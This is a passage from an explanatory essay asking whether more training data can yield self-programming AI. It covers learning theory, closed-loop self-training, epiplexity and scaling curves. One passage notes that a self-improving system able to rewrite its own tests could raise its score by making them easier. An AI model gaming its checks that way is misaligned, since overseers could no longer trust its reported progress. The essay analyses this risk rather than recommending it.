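# Whether more training data can lead to self-programming AI

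## The claim, the argument behind it and the terms it needs

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns an ability from examples rather than following rules that a person wrote. Such systems usually become more accurate as they get more training data. An old question is whether adding data could eventually lead to self-programming AI, meaning a system that changes its own code or its own training and keeps the change. One long-standing view is that it could not, because more data makes a system better at what it already does but no more able to redesign itself.

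An image classifier shows why that answer is appealing. The program receives a photograph as a grid of numbers and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as cat, dog or bus. Its engineers show it labelled pictures and adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the right labels get high probabilities. After ten thousand pictures it may still confuse huskies with wolves, and after ten million it may rarely do so, but it still returns only probabilities for the labels on its list. Nobody expects the next ten million pictures to yield a classifier that designs a better classifier, and the form of its output rules this out, because a list of label probabilities can't contain new code.

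A language model is a harder case. It also learns from one seemingly narrow task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), but it does so on a very large body of text that includes source code, bug reports, textbooks on machine learning and papers on how to train language models. The output is text too, so it can be a program. Most of the dispute is about whether the conclusion about the classifier also applies to the language model.

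### How training works

A system's training task is whatever its developers score it on while it learns. For the classifier the task is naming the picture, and for the language model it is predicting the next token. The score is usually a loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions, so lower is better. For a language model, the standard penalty that Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, set out comes to this when averaged over a text of n tokens:

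$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, given the tokens before it. At a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. At 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity. The penalty depends only on how well the model predicts the text, and the formula has no term for truth or good engineering. As Zenil and colleagues point out, this does not prevent a network from learning an internal procedure that improves its predictions.

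A low loss on the training examples proves little about how a system will handle new cases, since it might have memorised those examples. Developers therefore hold some examples back for testing. An in-distribution test uses cases from the same source as the training data, such as unseen photographs from the same collection. An out-of-distribution test uses cases from a different source, such as pencil sketches for a classifier trained on photographs. The boundary is fairly clear for that classifier but much less clear for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Disagreements about what such a model can do are often about which tests are out-of-distribution.

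Modern language models are first pretrained on the next-token prediction just described. Developers commonly follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the attempts that earn higher rewards become more likely in future. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a verifier, which is a check on the output that does not rely on the model's own judgement. Proof checkers, test suites and physical measurements can all serve as verifiers. In programming, for example, the model writes many candidate solutions, a test suite checks them, and training strengthens the patterns that produced the ones that pass.

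Reinforcement learning complicates the idea of "more data" because the model trains on its own attempts, which nobody collected. The information these attempts add to the model's existing knowledge is the verifier's result showing which ones worked.

### The four steps

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. More data from a source lowers a system's error on that source.
2. Training yields skill at the training task and at what resembles it.
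3. General self-programming is neither the training task nor something that resembles it.
4. So more data by itself will not yield general self-programming.

Step 2 has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, training ensures skill only at the training task and closely related tasks; other skills may emerge as by-products, but they are not guaranteed. On the strong reading, training cannot produce any other skill. Combined with step 3, the strong reading implies that data alone will never lead to self-programming AI, while the weak reading implies only that we can't count on it doing so. It is easy to defend the weak reading, which almost everyone would accept, and then draw the conclusion that only the strong reading supports.

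Step 3 depends on the word "resembles". The step is beyond dispute for the classifier. For a language model, though, predicting the next line of a machine-learning project's code appears to be a small piece of machine-learning engineering, so someone could accept even the strong form of step 2 and still reject step 3. A defender of the argument can answer that published text mostly records improvements already found and omits most of the failed attempts behind them. Predicting the report of a discovery is a different skill from making the next one. How much the two skills differ is an empirical question, and probably the main one dividing the two camps.

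The phrase "by itself" is also ambiguous. In the narrow sense, developers add data and change nothing else, so the network design and training task stay the same and the model gets no search or tools. The broad sense also includes new training methods, search over many candidate answers, and software that lets the model run code. The narrow claim is easier to defend but less relevant to practice, because AI companies change all of these things at once. In one sense the narrow claim is even trivial, since a trained model is a file of numbers that turns text into more text, and it cannot edit anything until someone connects its output to a computer that will carry out the edits. The narrow claim is interesting only if it allows at least that connection and is about whether added data alone would teach the model to use the connection to edit itself.

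### Grades of self-programming

The least ambitious activity that people describe as self-programming is writing code on request. A person asks for a function, the model writes it and the person runs it, which leaves the model unchanged. This holds even when the code is for training another model. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence behind claims of self-improvement, contains a simple test for such cases, which is whether the improvement loop changes the weights, memory or surrounding software of the system that runs it. A system that improves only a separate target may be excellent at engineering, but it has not programmed itself.

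The next grade is lasting self-change, in which the system alters its own code, training or weights, or its scaffold, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Scaffolds are the easiest place to begin because they consist of readable text and code that the model can edit like any other file. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts methods partly by how long a change lasts. When a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, the benefit ends with the task. Some systems adjust their weights during a session and lose the adjustment afterwards. Changes to the scaffold can accumulate indefinitely. Only a change that the system keeps counts as self-programming here, which excludes much of what the literature calls "self-refinement". The idea is older than language models. Eurisko, a program that Douglas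 Lenat began in the late 1970s, modified its own heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search, but only within narrow domains.

Recursive self-improvement also requires each improvement to make the system better at producing the next one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this formulation to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in the 2000s defined it as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on tasks. A system that made its own code a little faster in each of a hundred rounds would not meet this definition if it were no better at finding improvements in the last round than in the first. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* therefore records separately whether a study claims that gains build up across rounds, that the improving process itself gets better, or that progress accelerates.

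According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), self-improvement can involve AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers, rather than a single program rewriting itself, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. This makes the "self" harder to identify. If a model helps a company's staff train its successor, the company has improved its own research process, but whether the model has improved itself depends on what one counts as the "self".

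In step 3, "general" means that no human supplies the goal, the test and the tools. Suppose an engineer tells a model to make its own scaffold use less memory, and gives it a script that measures memory and a safe environment to work in. If the model succeeds and keeps the change, this is self-programming, but it isn't general, because the engineer supplied all three. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external standard, and open-ended self-refinement, in which the system also modifies the standard or the process of improvement. Nearly all the papers in their survey are about the bounded kind, usually with an automatic signal that scores each change and a person who audits the outcome.

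*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes autonomous recursive self-improvement as needing only "limited human direction", and allows for continued dependence on human infrastructure. Anyone who makes a claim about such self-improvement should specify how much humans do and at which points.

AlphaZero shows how far a system can get without meeting this condition. Google DeepMind's program learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, so it could make as much training data as its computers allowed, and it became stronger than any human player. Its designers had supplied the rules and the definition of winning, and playing more games made it better at the game. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2020) uses AlphaZero as its example of a system that cannot become a general agent, meaning one that can act in many different contexts. In step 3, "general"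 instead means independent of human direction, which AlphaZero also isn't.

### Who has made the argument

The position that the argument opposes took its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good guessed that the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. But his reasoning starts from a machine that already outdoes people at design, and leaves open how anyone would build one. The four-step argument is therefore compatible with Good's, because it denies that more data alone leads to such a machine.

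By 2007, many researchers in AI and cognitive science used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the supposed mistake of thinking that a machine could go on improving itself without limit (Hall, *Self-improving AI*). Their claim is wider than the one about training data because it covers every kind of learning machine. Hall collects three arguments for it. One is that many animal species learn, but each has a ceiling, and no chimpanzee will ever build a chimpanzee-level AI however long it works. Humans too grow into a fairly stable understanding of the world and do not experience runaway self-improvement.

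The argument from experience is closest to step 2. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, listed self-improvement among its topics, and half a century of attempts followed. These produced two kinds of system. Some learned from experience, but only within an area their designers had chosen. Others were general, but gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them. Eurisko and its predecessor AM came closest to self-improvement, but then stopped making progress. Hall's remaining argument gives a reason why this split might be unavoidable. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, because the examples alone never settle which pattern is right. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrower. It would follow that any learner fast enough to be useful is limited in scope.

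Hall nonetheless concludes that unbounded self-improvement is possible. Evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, and by the logic of the bootstrap fallacy it should have stalled at single-celled life. Hall finds the example of the scientific community most compelling. Individual scientists have limited memories and get stuck in their assumptions, but the community tries out many different biases and has no visible upper bound on what it can learn. A machine with human-level intelligence could be copied to form such a community. Hall expects self-improvement to need many AIs at the level of research scientists, and therefore to start slowly. Hall also distinguishes it from an increase in speed, since the same software on a computer a thousand times faster would finish its work sooner but couldn't learn anything new in kind. However, Hall's evidence against the fallacy has little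 bearing on data, because evolution and science both work by trying things and discarding what fails, which is closer to reinforcement learning with a verifier than to pretraining on more text.

The version closest to the four steps is the "meta-intelligence" argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016). Walsh objects that believers in an intelligence explosion confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to improve one's ability to do it. A system might use machine learning to get better at understanding text or proving mathematical identities, but that would be no reason to think it could also improve its underlying learning algorithm. Walsh thinks the same is true of people, who find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning in general.

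Walsh was answering Chalmers's *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of Good's idea. Chalmers had suggested that soon after machine learning produces an AI, "we" will be able to improve the learning algorithm and so get a better AI. Here "we" means human researchers, at least at first. In a point-by-point reply to Walsh, *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) uses Chalmers's argument by induction: if each system can build a slightly more capable successor, enough generations lead to superintelligence. The argument relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design the next system. This does not quite answer Walsh's objection, because the induction assumes that design capacity and Walsh doubts that skill at tasks brings it at all.

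People have argued more bluntly online that today's machines improve through learning but do not improve themselves, because researchers, not the machines, add the data or change the algorithms. This was mostly accurate for a long time, with Eurisko as the usual counterexample, but it does not show that researchers must always do this work.

Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion about general intelligence by a different argument. Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that computers cannot acquire human-like intelligence because they have no body, childhood or culture, and later writers have applied the point to chatbots. They say a system that is not in the world cannot reliably tell a thing from a description of it. If they are right, more text will not help, because it only adds more descriptions. Critics have answered that Dreyfus was criticizing the rule-based AI of his time, which did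 not learn. The argument also applies less well to self-programming than to conversation or cooking, because a model with a scaffold can act directly on a program and its test results, which are not descriptions of something that exists elsewhere.

Recent versions of the argument take account of reinforcement learning. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) accepts that training with verifiers has produced real gains in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check the answers. But Salvaggio argues that this progress does not show that models are gaining whatever else they would need to drive their own improvement. This applies step 2 to the broad reading of "by itself", but replaces the range of the data with the range of the verifier. Zenil and colleagues state the doubt mathematically for models that train on their own output.

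The opposing view is that general abilities emerge from better prediction, because a system that predicts a broad enough body of human work well enough has to acquire many of the skills that went into it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, defends a version of this view in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. His reason is that as the loss of OpenAI's models fell, they gained abilities nobody had designed or foreseen.

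## What theory says a learner can and cannot get from data

Step 1 of the argument, that more data from a source lowers a system's error on that source, is mathematically proven for simple learners. The proof also shows where this guarantee ends, and that limit is the best theoretical support for step 2.

### Why error falls

Suppose a learner must choose one rule from a fixed list of M candidates, each of which labels any photograph as a husky or a wolf. A rule's true error is the share of all photographs from the source that it gets wrong. Nobody can observe the true error directly, but the learner can estimate it from the training error, the share of n training photographs that the rule gets wrong, much as an opinion poll estimates an election result. If the training photographs are independent random draws from the source, the chance that any one rule's training error differs from its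 true error by more than ε is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

But the learner picks whichever rule did best in training, and on a long list some rule may have done well by luck. To allow for this, add up the chances for all M rules, which gives $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Set this total equal to δ, the acceptable risk of a misleading result, and solve for ε. The answer is a bound that holds for every rule on the list with probability at least 1 − δ:

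$$|\text{training error} - \text{true error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With a million rules, a risk of 5 percent and 10,000 photographs, the gap is at most about 0.03, so a rule that gets 2 percent of the training photographs wrong will get no more than about 5 percent of new ones wrong. With a million photographs, the gap shrinks to 0.003. The number of rules matters much less because the gap depends on its logarithm. With a trillion rules and 10,000 photographs, the gap is only 0.04.

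For large neural networks this bound is useless. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that the formula gives a gap above 1, which excludes nothing, until n passes about 5.5 billion. Yet networks often do well on new cases after training on far fewer examples than they have weights. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) shows how this can happen in a case simple enough to analyse, where polynomial curves are fitted to noisy samples of a smooth function. As the number of polynomial terms increased, test error fell, rose to a peak when there were as many terms as samples, and then fell again. Past the peak, infinitely many curves pass through every sample, so the choice among them depends on the training method. The standard method favours low-degree terms, which suits smooth functions.

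Accuracy therefore comes partly from the data and partly from inductive bias. According to one of the arguments that Hall collected, inductive bias speeds up learning only by narrowing what can be learned. In the curve-fitting example, however, once there were more terms than samples, a wide range of bias strengths worked almost equally well across three different target functions. Three curves are very little evidence about general intelligence, but they suggest that the trade-off between speed and breadth is less strict than this argument implies.

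All of this concerns test cases from the source that supplied the training data, which is how Lavie and colleagues define generalisation. Zenil and colleagues illustrate the problem outside that source with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which fits infinitely many rules that diverge afterwards. Doubling the position k gives 10 as the fifth number, while the rule $2k + (k-1)(k-2)(k-3)(k-4)$ gives the same first four numbers and then 34. If the source only ever supplies the first four positions, a billion more examples will repeat the same four numbers, and both rules will keep a perfect score. The bound holds for both rules but doesn't cover the fifth position.

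This supports the weak reading of step 2, on which training ensures skill only near the training task, but it does not support the strong reading. If the sequence really is the even numbers, a learner that settled on doubling would be right about position five, and the proof does not show that this is unlikely.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved a more pessimistic result in the 1990s, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible worlds, no learning method beats any other on unseen cases. A method that always predicts the opposite of the pattern it has found does just as well as one that follows the pattern. Suppose a task has eight possible inputs, each labeled yes or no, and a learner has seen the labels of six. There are four ways to label the remaining two. If all four are equally likely, any pair of guesses will be right about one of the two inputs on average,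 whatever the first six labels were. Seeing a seventh label doesn't help the learner predict the eighth.

The theorem gives every labelling equal weight, and almost all labellings are noise. With a thousand inputs there are 2^1000 labellings, and fewer than one in 2^900 has a description shorter than 100 bits. Real tasks come overwhelmingly from that tiny regular fraction. If they were spread evenly over all labellings, nothing would transfer from one task to another and more data would help very little.

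A genetic study may measure many thousands of genes in a few hundred patients, which leaves far more unknowns than equations. Such a problem generally has no single solution, but if only a handful of the genes matter, standard methods can often find them. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) concludes from two decades of such work that the number of unknowns is rarely the fundamental obstacle, because structure, such as only a few unknowns mattering, makes otherwise hopeless inference possible.

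A model's ability to learn self-programming from internet text depends on whether that text shares structure with the work of improving an AI system. Plausibly a good deal of it does, since people debug a web server and a training run in similar ways. Whether it does is an empirical question, which a theorem that averages over all possible worlds can't answer.

Structure in data is no use to a learner that can't find it in a reasonable time. Suppose someone hides a group of mutual friends in a large random network of acquaintances. Checking every possible group would in principle reveal even a fairly small one, but it would take far too long. Researchers believe that any fast method needs the hidden group to be much bigger. Maleki and colleagues describe similar gaps between what is detectable in principle and what is detectable quickly in many statistical problems, and more data closes some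 of these gaps. More data can therefore let a learner with limited computation find patterns it otherwise couldn't, as well as sharpen its estimates.

Their review also warns that an impossibility proof may not apply to every method. One popular kind of proof covers only methods that learn from noisy averages of the data. For one problem with p dimensions, it implies that fast methods of that type need on the order of p³ samples, but a different fast method succeeds with about p². At p = 100, this is roughly ten thousand samples instead of a million. The proof is correct about the methods it covers, but it does not establish a limit on the problem itself.

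### Observation and intervention

Some questions can't be answered with a given kind of data, however much of it a learner collects. Suppose a table records, for thousands of AI models, whether the developers used a certain training trick and whether the model scored well. Each answer is yes half the time, and the two answers match in 80 percent of rows. The trick may raise scores, or developers may mostly use it on models that are already doing well. Both explanations can produce exactly the same table, and more rows only make the 80 percent estimate more precise. But if developers apply the trick to new models regardless of how well they are already doing, 80 percent will score well under the first explanation and only 50 percent under the second.

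Zenil and colleagues point out that different mechanisms can produce the same observations, so fitting the observations doesn't by itself identify the mechanism. Choosing between mechanisms takes further assumptions, an intervention or some other information that distinguishes them. This limit is especially relevant to self-programming, which is by definition an intervention. A system that is about to change its own training needs to predict the effect of the change, and data on which features tend to occur together may not be enough for that.

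Text also records the results of interventions. Machine-learning papers are full of ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one component and retrain the system to see what it contributed. A bug report that describes how a crash stopped after someone changed one line also records an intervention. A language model that learns to predict such documents learns about the results of other people's experiments. The main weakness of this source is that it covers only systems that existed when the documents were written.

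An AI agent with access to a computer can fill the gaps by running the missing experiment. In the example above, it would turn the trick on and off at random across a few dozen small models and compare the scores. Such experiments are much easier to run in software than in medicine or economics. However, this is no longer "more data by itself" in the narrow sense, because the agent's own actions produce the data. The observation gap is therefore a much stronger argument against relying on passive data than against systems that can act.

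### What processing cannot add

Information theory supplies another limit. The mutual information between two quantities, written I, is the number of bits by which learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. Let W be a fact about the outside world, X some data that bear on it, and Y anything that someone computes from X without consulting W again. The data-processing inequality is then

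$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;X)$$

When a language model writes its own training text, that text can't contain more information about the outside world than the model's weights already did, because it comes from those weights and a random number generator. A second model that learns only from that text can't contain more either. Similarly, if a blurred photograph of a car narrows its number plate down to four equally likely possibilities, two bits of information are missing. Software that works only from the photograph can produce a sharp, convincing plate, but it can't recover the missing two bits.

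This looks like a short proof that AI systems can't bootstrap themselves. Zenil and colleagues, who are generally sceptical of self-improvement, nevertheless warn against using it that way. Their example is a list of n positions, exactly one of which has a mark. The complete list determines where the mark is, but a searcher with time to check only b positions learns, on average,

$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

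bits about it. With 1,024 positions the full answer is worth 10 bits, and checking half of them yields 5.5. More searching raises the figure to 10 although the list never changes. The inequality sets a ceiling on what anyone can extract, and practical learners usually work far below that ceiling.

The inequality also applies only to facts that the starting material doesn't already determine. Whether a new sorting program is correct follows from its code and the meaning of the programming language, so a system can work it out by computation alone. How fast the program runs also depends on the chip, so the system needs a measurement or a good description of the chip. Improving an AI system involves both types of question, and the inequality restricts progress only on the second.

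### A model that learns from its own output

The strongest theoretical argument against self-improvement through more data concerns closed-loop training, in which the data, the targets and the judgements all come from the model or its copies. Zenil and colleagues derive it in two lines. Let Q be the probabilities that the current model assigns to different texts, and let R be those of a successor that trains on samples from Q. The successor's expected loss is

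$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

The first term, the entropy of Q, is the minimum loss, which remains because the samples are partly random. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far R is from Q. It is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

Suppose a coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, but a model estimates 70 percent. If a successor trains on flips the model generated, it gets a lower loss by estimating 70 percent (0.611) than by estimating the correct 80 percent (0.639), so training pushes it away from the truth. Generating more flips would not correct this error. With few flips, the successor also picks up random errors, which accumulate over generations and can lead to the degradation known as model collapse.

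A modest amount of outside data changes the result. Suppose that in each round a share α of the new model comes from the true distribution P and the rest from the current model:

$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha P + (1-\alpha)Q_t$$

Each round then multiplies the remaining gap between the model and P by 1 − α. At α = 0.1, ten rounds leave 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, of the original gap and move the estimate for the coin from 70 to 76.5 percent. After 44 rounds, less than 1 percent of the gap remains. Zenil and colleagues show that the outside share need not stay above a fixed minimum for the gap to close, although earlier work on such loops sometimes assumed it must. Whether the gap closes depends on the total amount of correction over time. If the share shrinks as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap still closes completely. If it shrinks as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the gap remains forever.

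Even in the favourable cases, the model only converges on P. If P is the distribution of human writing, the loop ends with a perfect imitation of human writing. Going beyond this requires a verifier or some other criterion besides resemblance. AlphaZero generated all its own games, but its loop wasn't closed because the rules of chess determined who had won.

Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small experiment. They chose 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a string of bits, and gave a search program the first eight bits of each string. In each of 14 rounds, the program added one bit to its evidence and revised its guess about the rule. In the closed version, each new bit came from the program's current guess, and it ended up predicting 54 percent of the next 64 bits correctly, barely better than chance. When each new bit was instead the true value at a random position,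 accuracy reached 99 percent and the program identified 42 of the 48 rules exactly. When it was the true value at the position where the program's leading candidates disagreed most, accuracy reached 100 percent and the program identified all 48 rules.

The closed version was almost bound to fail, because it never received another fact about the hidden rule. Yet its guesses agreed perfectly with its accumulated evidence throughout, as they did in the two successful versions, so a system in this situation has no internal sign that it has stopped learning.

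In the same paper, Zenil and colleagues tested whether 26 language models approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The test is not evidence about self-training. The models came from five families and had between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters. They had to continue sequences made up of three digits, and the researchers compared them with a simple predictor that only counts how often each digit has appeared. An ideal mixture that gives this predictor a 10 percent weight can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it in total. After 24 digits of the sequence it handled worst, every model was further behind than that. The smallest gap was 4.5 bits, the median 36.5 and the largest 128.

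This is reasonable evidence that training on next-token prediction doesn't automatically produce an ideal predictor. But the 10 percent weight is a choice, and an ideal mixture with a smaller weight could also settle at a constant 7 to 13 bits behind, as the three best models did over longer sequences. Size had no consistent effect on how closely the models followed the ideal weighting. One family moved towards it as the models grew and another moved away, and both trends changed when the digits had spaces between them. None of the models trained on its own output, so the test adds nothing to the mathematical case against closed loops.

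Zenil and colleagues concede that their limit doesn't apply to a system that builds an explicit model of how something works, such as a program or an equation, derives predictions from it and checks them against something independent. They call this "symbolic model synthesis", but it doesn't need a separate symbolic component. A language model that writes programs, runs tests and keeps what works would qualify. They say the developers of Fable and Astra, the current model lines of Anthropic and OpenAI, have moved in this direction, and they regard these systems as better though still limited candidates. They are therefore arguing against pure imitation, which the leading companies no longer rely on.

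They think the remaining difficulty lies in the checks. A chess program can use the same definition of winning forever, but a system that improves in general would at some point have to improve its own tests and goals. If it can rewrite a test, it can also raise its score by making the test easier. No amount of extra data removes this problem, which bears on the word "general" in step 3.

### What a limited learner can extract

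Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited time to compute. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Finzi, Qiu and colleagues argue that this assumption leads people to underestimate what data can teach. They propose measuring epiplexity, the amount of structure a learner with limited computation can extract from a dataset.

To define it, imagine sending a dataset X to someone in as few bits as possible. The message has two parts, a program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, and the extra bits needed to specify the actual data given those probabilities. The program must run within a time limit T. Among all programs that do, let P* be the one that minimises the expected total length:

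$$P^* = \arg\min_P \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

The epiplexity of X is the length of P* in bits, and the rest of the message is its time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this observer. An endless repetition of 01 has almost no epiplexity or entropy, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Random digits have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program helps predict them. Computer code and prose have substantial epiplexity, because predicting them well takes a long program.

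Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A rough estimate is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. If a network trains on a million tokens and its loss averages half a bit per token above its final value, it has absorbed about 500,000 bits, or some 60 kilobytes. A more rigorous method, in which a second network learns from the first, usually gives estimates several times lower but ranks datasets in mostly the same order.

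The paper uses the measure to resolve three apparent paradoxes, in each of which a true theorem seems to conflict with experience. In one, the standard theorems imply that a fixed procedure can't create information, yet AlphaZero gained megabytes of chess knowledge from rules that fit on a page. The rules already contain all of that knowledge for an observer with unlimited time, but a limited observer can learn something new by carrying out the computation. Whether it is worth learning depends on the procedure.

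To show this, Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells where each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, they learned the pattern almost at once. Under rule 30, they made no progress because the result looked like pure noise. Under rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly as they learned partial regularities. The programs for the three rules are about equally short and take the same time to run, but only rule 54 produced data with much epiplexity. The result gives some support to training on synthetic data, provided the data come from the right kind of process.

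Another theorem implies that learning X and then Y gives as much information in total as learning Y and then X, but for limited learners the order matters a great deal. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. Finzi and colleagues presented the same chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, so a model could obtain the position by following the moves. The other gave the position first, so the model had to work out how the game might have got there. The second format led to higher loss and higher epiplexity.

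The remaining paradox concerns the calculation Zenil and colleagues rely on. A model that minimises its loss can at best match the process that produced its data, so it seems unable to learn anything the process didn't contain. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a detective novel in which the culprit's name comes near the end. The author may have picked the culprit first and invented the clues afterwards, without ever having to solve the crime, but a model has to solve it to predict the name.

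One version of this experiment allows exact measurement. A program made a random table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others, used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols, and then hid part of the table. A model was given the rest of the table and had to predict each symbol in the sequence from the ones before it. The model reached the lowest loss theoretically possible. To do this, it had to use the visible entries and infer the hidden ones from the sequence, although the program that generated the data did no inference. Epiplexity was highest when part of the table was hidden and part visible, because the model then needed both skills.

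Conway's Game of Life is their example of a related effect. In a grid of live and dead cells, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. These two rules alone produce recognisable objects, including blocks that stay put and "gliders" that move diagonally. An observer with enough time can predict the grid's future by simulating every step. An observer without that time can predict it only by learning what kinds of object there are, how fast they move and what happens when they collide. That takes a much longer program than the two rules, so the observer with less time has to learn more.

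Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence, but they observed the effect with rule 54. Epiplexity rose at first as they gave the models more computation. Past a certain threshold, a model that worked through the intermediate steps one by one suddenly became the better choice, and epiplexity dropped. The smaller models had relied on richer structure in place of the computation they couldn't carry out. Finzi and colleagues expect that no realistic amount of computation will reach such a threshold for natural data such as text.

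In the same framework, epiplexity grows with the size of the dataset if computation is unlimited and loss falls with data according to the usual formula. The values fitted to language models imply that doubling the text raises epiplexity by about 64 percent. On this estimate, a bigger dataset gives the model more structure to learn as well as improving the skills it already has, though with diminishing returns.

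There is less evidence that this structure is useful for other tasks. Finzi and colleagues gave further training to chess models that had learned from each of the two formats. Both groups did equally well on puzzles that ask for the best move. The models that had learned from the harder format did clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much, a task further from their original training. In a comparison of data types using models of up to 160 million parameters, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was random to the model. This ranking fits the theory, since training on text is commonly found to help with a wider range of tasks than training on images.

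They also re-examined an earlier experiment with a method that automatically favours whichever parts of the training data are currently reducing loss fastest. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way did better on a set of seven tasks, and its data turned out to have higher epiplexity. All of these results are correlations, and text and images differ in many other respects. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures how much structure a model picks up, whether or not that structure is relevant to a particular task.

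### Where the two papers conflict

The two papers disagree less about the mathematics than their titles suggest. Finzi and colleagues write that computation can create information, by which they mean information that a learner with limited computing power can use. When Zenil and colleagues write that it can't, they mean the total that an observer with unlimited computing power could extract. Both papers accept the data-processing inequality and give a formal account of how extra computation gets more out of the same data. Finzi and colleagues also don't show a closed loop improving itself, because the right answers in each of their experiments came from outside the model, from an automaton's update rule, records of real chess games or text that people wrote.

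Zenil and colleagues and Finzi and colleagues disagree about what a model gains by matching a distribution. Zenil and colleagues treat a perfect match as the limit of what a model can gain, and they are right about the model's output. But the output doesn't determine what is inside the model, and Finzi and colleagues show that a learner may need machinery that the source of its data never had. This makes no difference for a plain language model that copies itself, because the original already writes by predicting each token from those before it, and the copy needs no other skill to do the same.

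A successor could learn a skill that its predecessor lacked if the predecessor generates the training data using information that the successor doesn't see. For example, a model could choose two small primes, multiply them and write the product before the primes. A successor that trains on many such examples would have to learn some way of factoring, even though every token of its training data came from the model. Zenil and colleagues could reply that arithmetic guarantees the answers here and so serves as an outside check. That seems fair, but it also shows that a loop may need very little to count as open. Neither paper tests a language model in such a loop.

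The other conflict is over whether good prediction shows that a learner has found the mechanism behind the data. Zenil and colleagues gave several predictors the first 16 bits of a string generated by a hidden rule. One statistical method predicted the next bit far better than a small neural network did, but it was no better at continuing the string for another 64 bits. They conclude that better prediction isn't evidence of having found the mechanism. The experiment is weak evidence about language models, because 16 bits is very little training data and the methods that did well had a ready-made list of candidate rules that included the right one. Finzi and colleagues think that predicting sufficiently rich data often does force a learner to find mechanisms. But they don't treat low loss as evidence of this either, because in their chess experiment the format with the higher loss produced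 the better model. Their work offers a plausible explanation for Pachocki's view that general ability comes with falling loss, but also a reason to doubt that loss is the right measure.

This mainly moves the dispute over the four steps from step 2 to step 3. The model that inferred the hidden part of the table needed that skill to predict the next symbol, so the skill was related to its training task, and the result is compatible even with the strong reading of step 2. But the result is a reason not to assume that a training task is narrow because it is simple to describe. If predicting the next token of a detective novel can require solving the crime, then predicting the next line of a research log may require some of the skill that went into the research.

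## Experiments that add data and measure accuracy

The bounds for simple learners guarantee that error falls as data grow, but they give no useful rate for large networks. Researchers measure that rate by training networks on increasingly large samples from one source and plotting each network's error against sample size. The resulting learning curves are the best evidence for step 1. They are smooth enough to fit with a short formula, which also shows how much more data each further gain requires.

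### Learning curves in four domains

An early and unusually broad set of measurements came from the Chinese technology company Baidu. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, tested six kinds of network on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they shuffled a large dataset and took samples from it, each about twice the size of the one before. They searched for the network size that did best on each sample and scored every network on the same held-out examples. In all four domains the error ε followed a power law:

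$$\varepsilon = a\,m^{-b}$$

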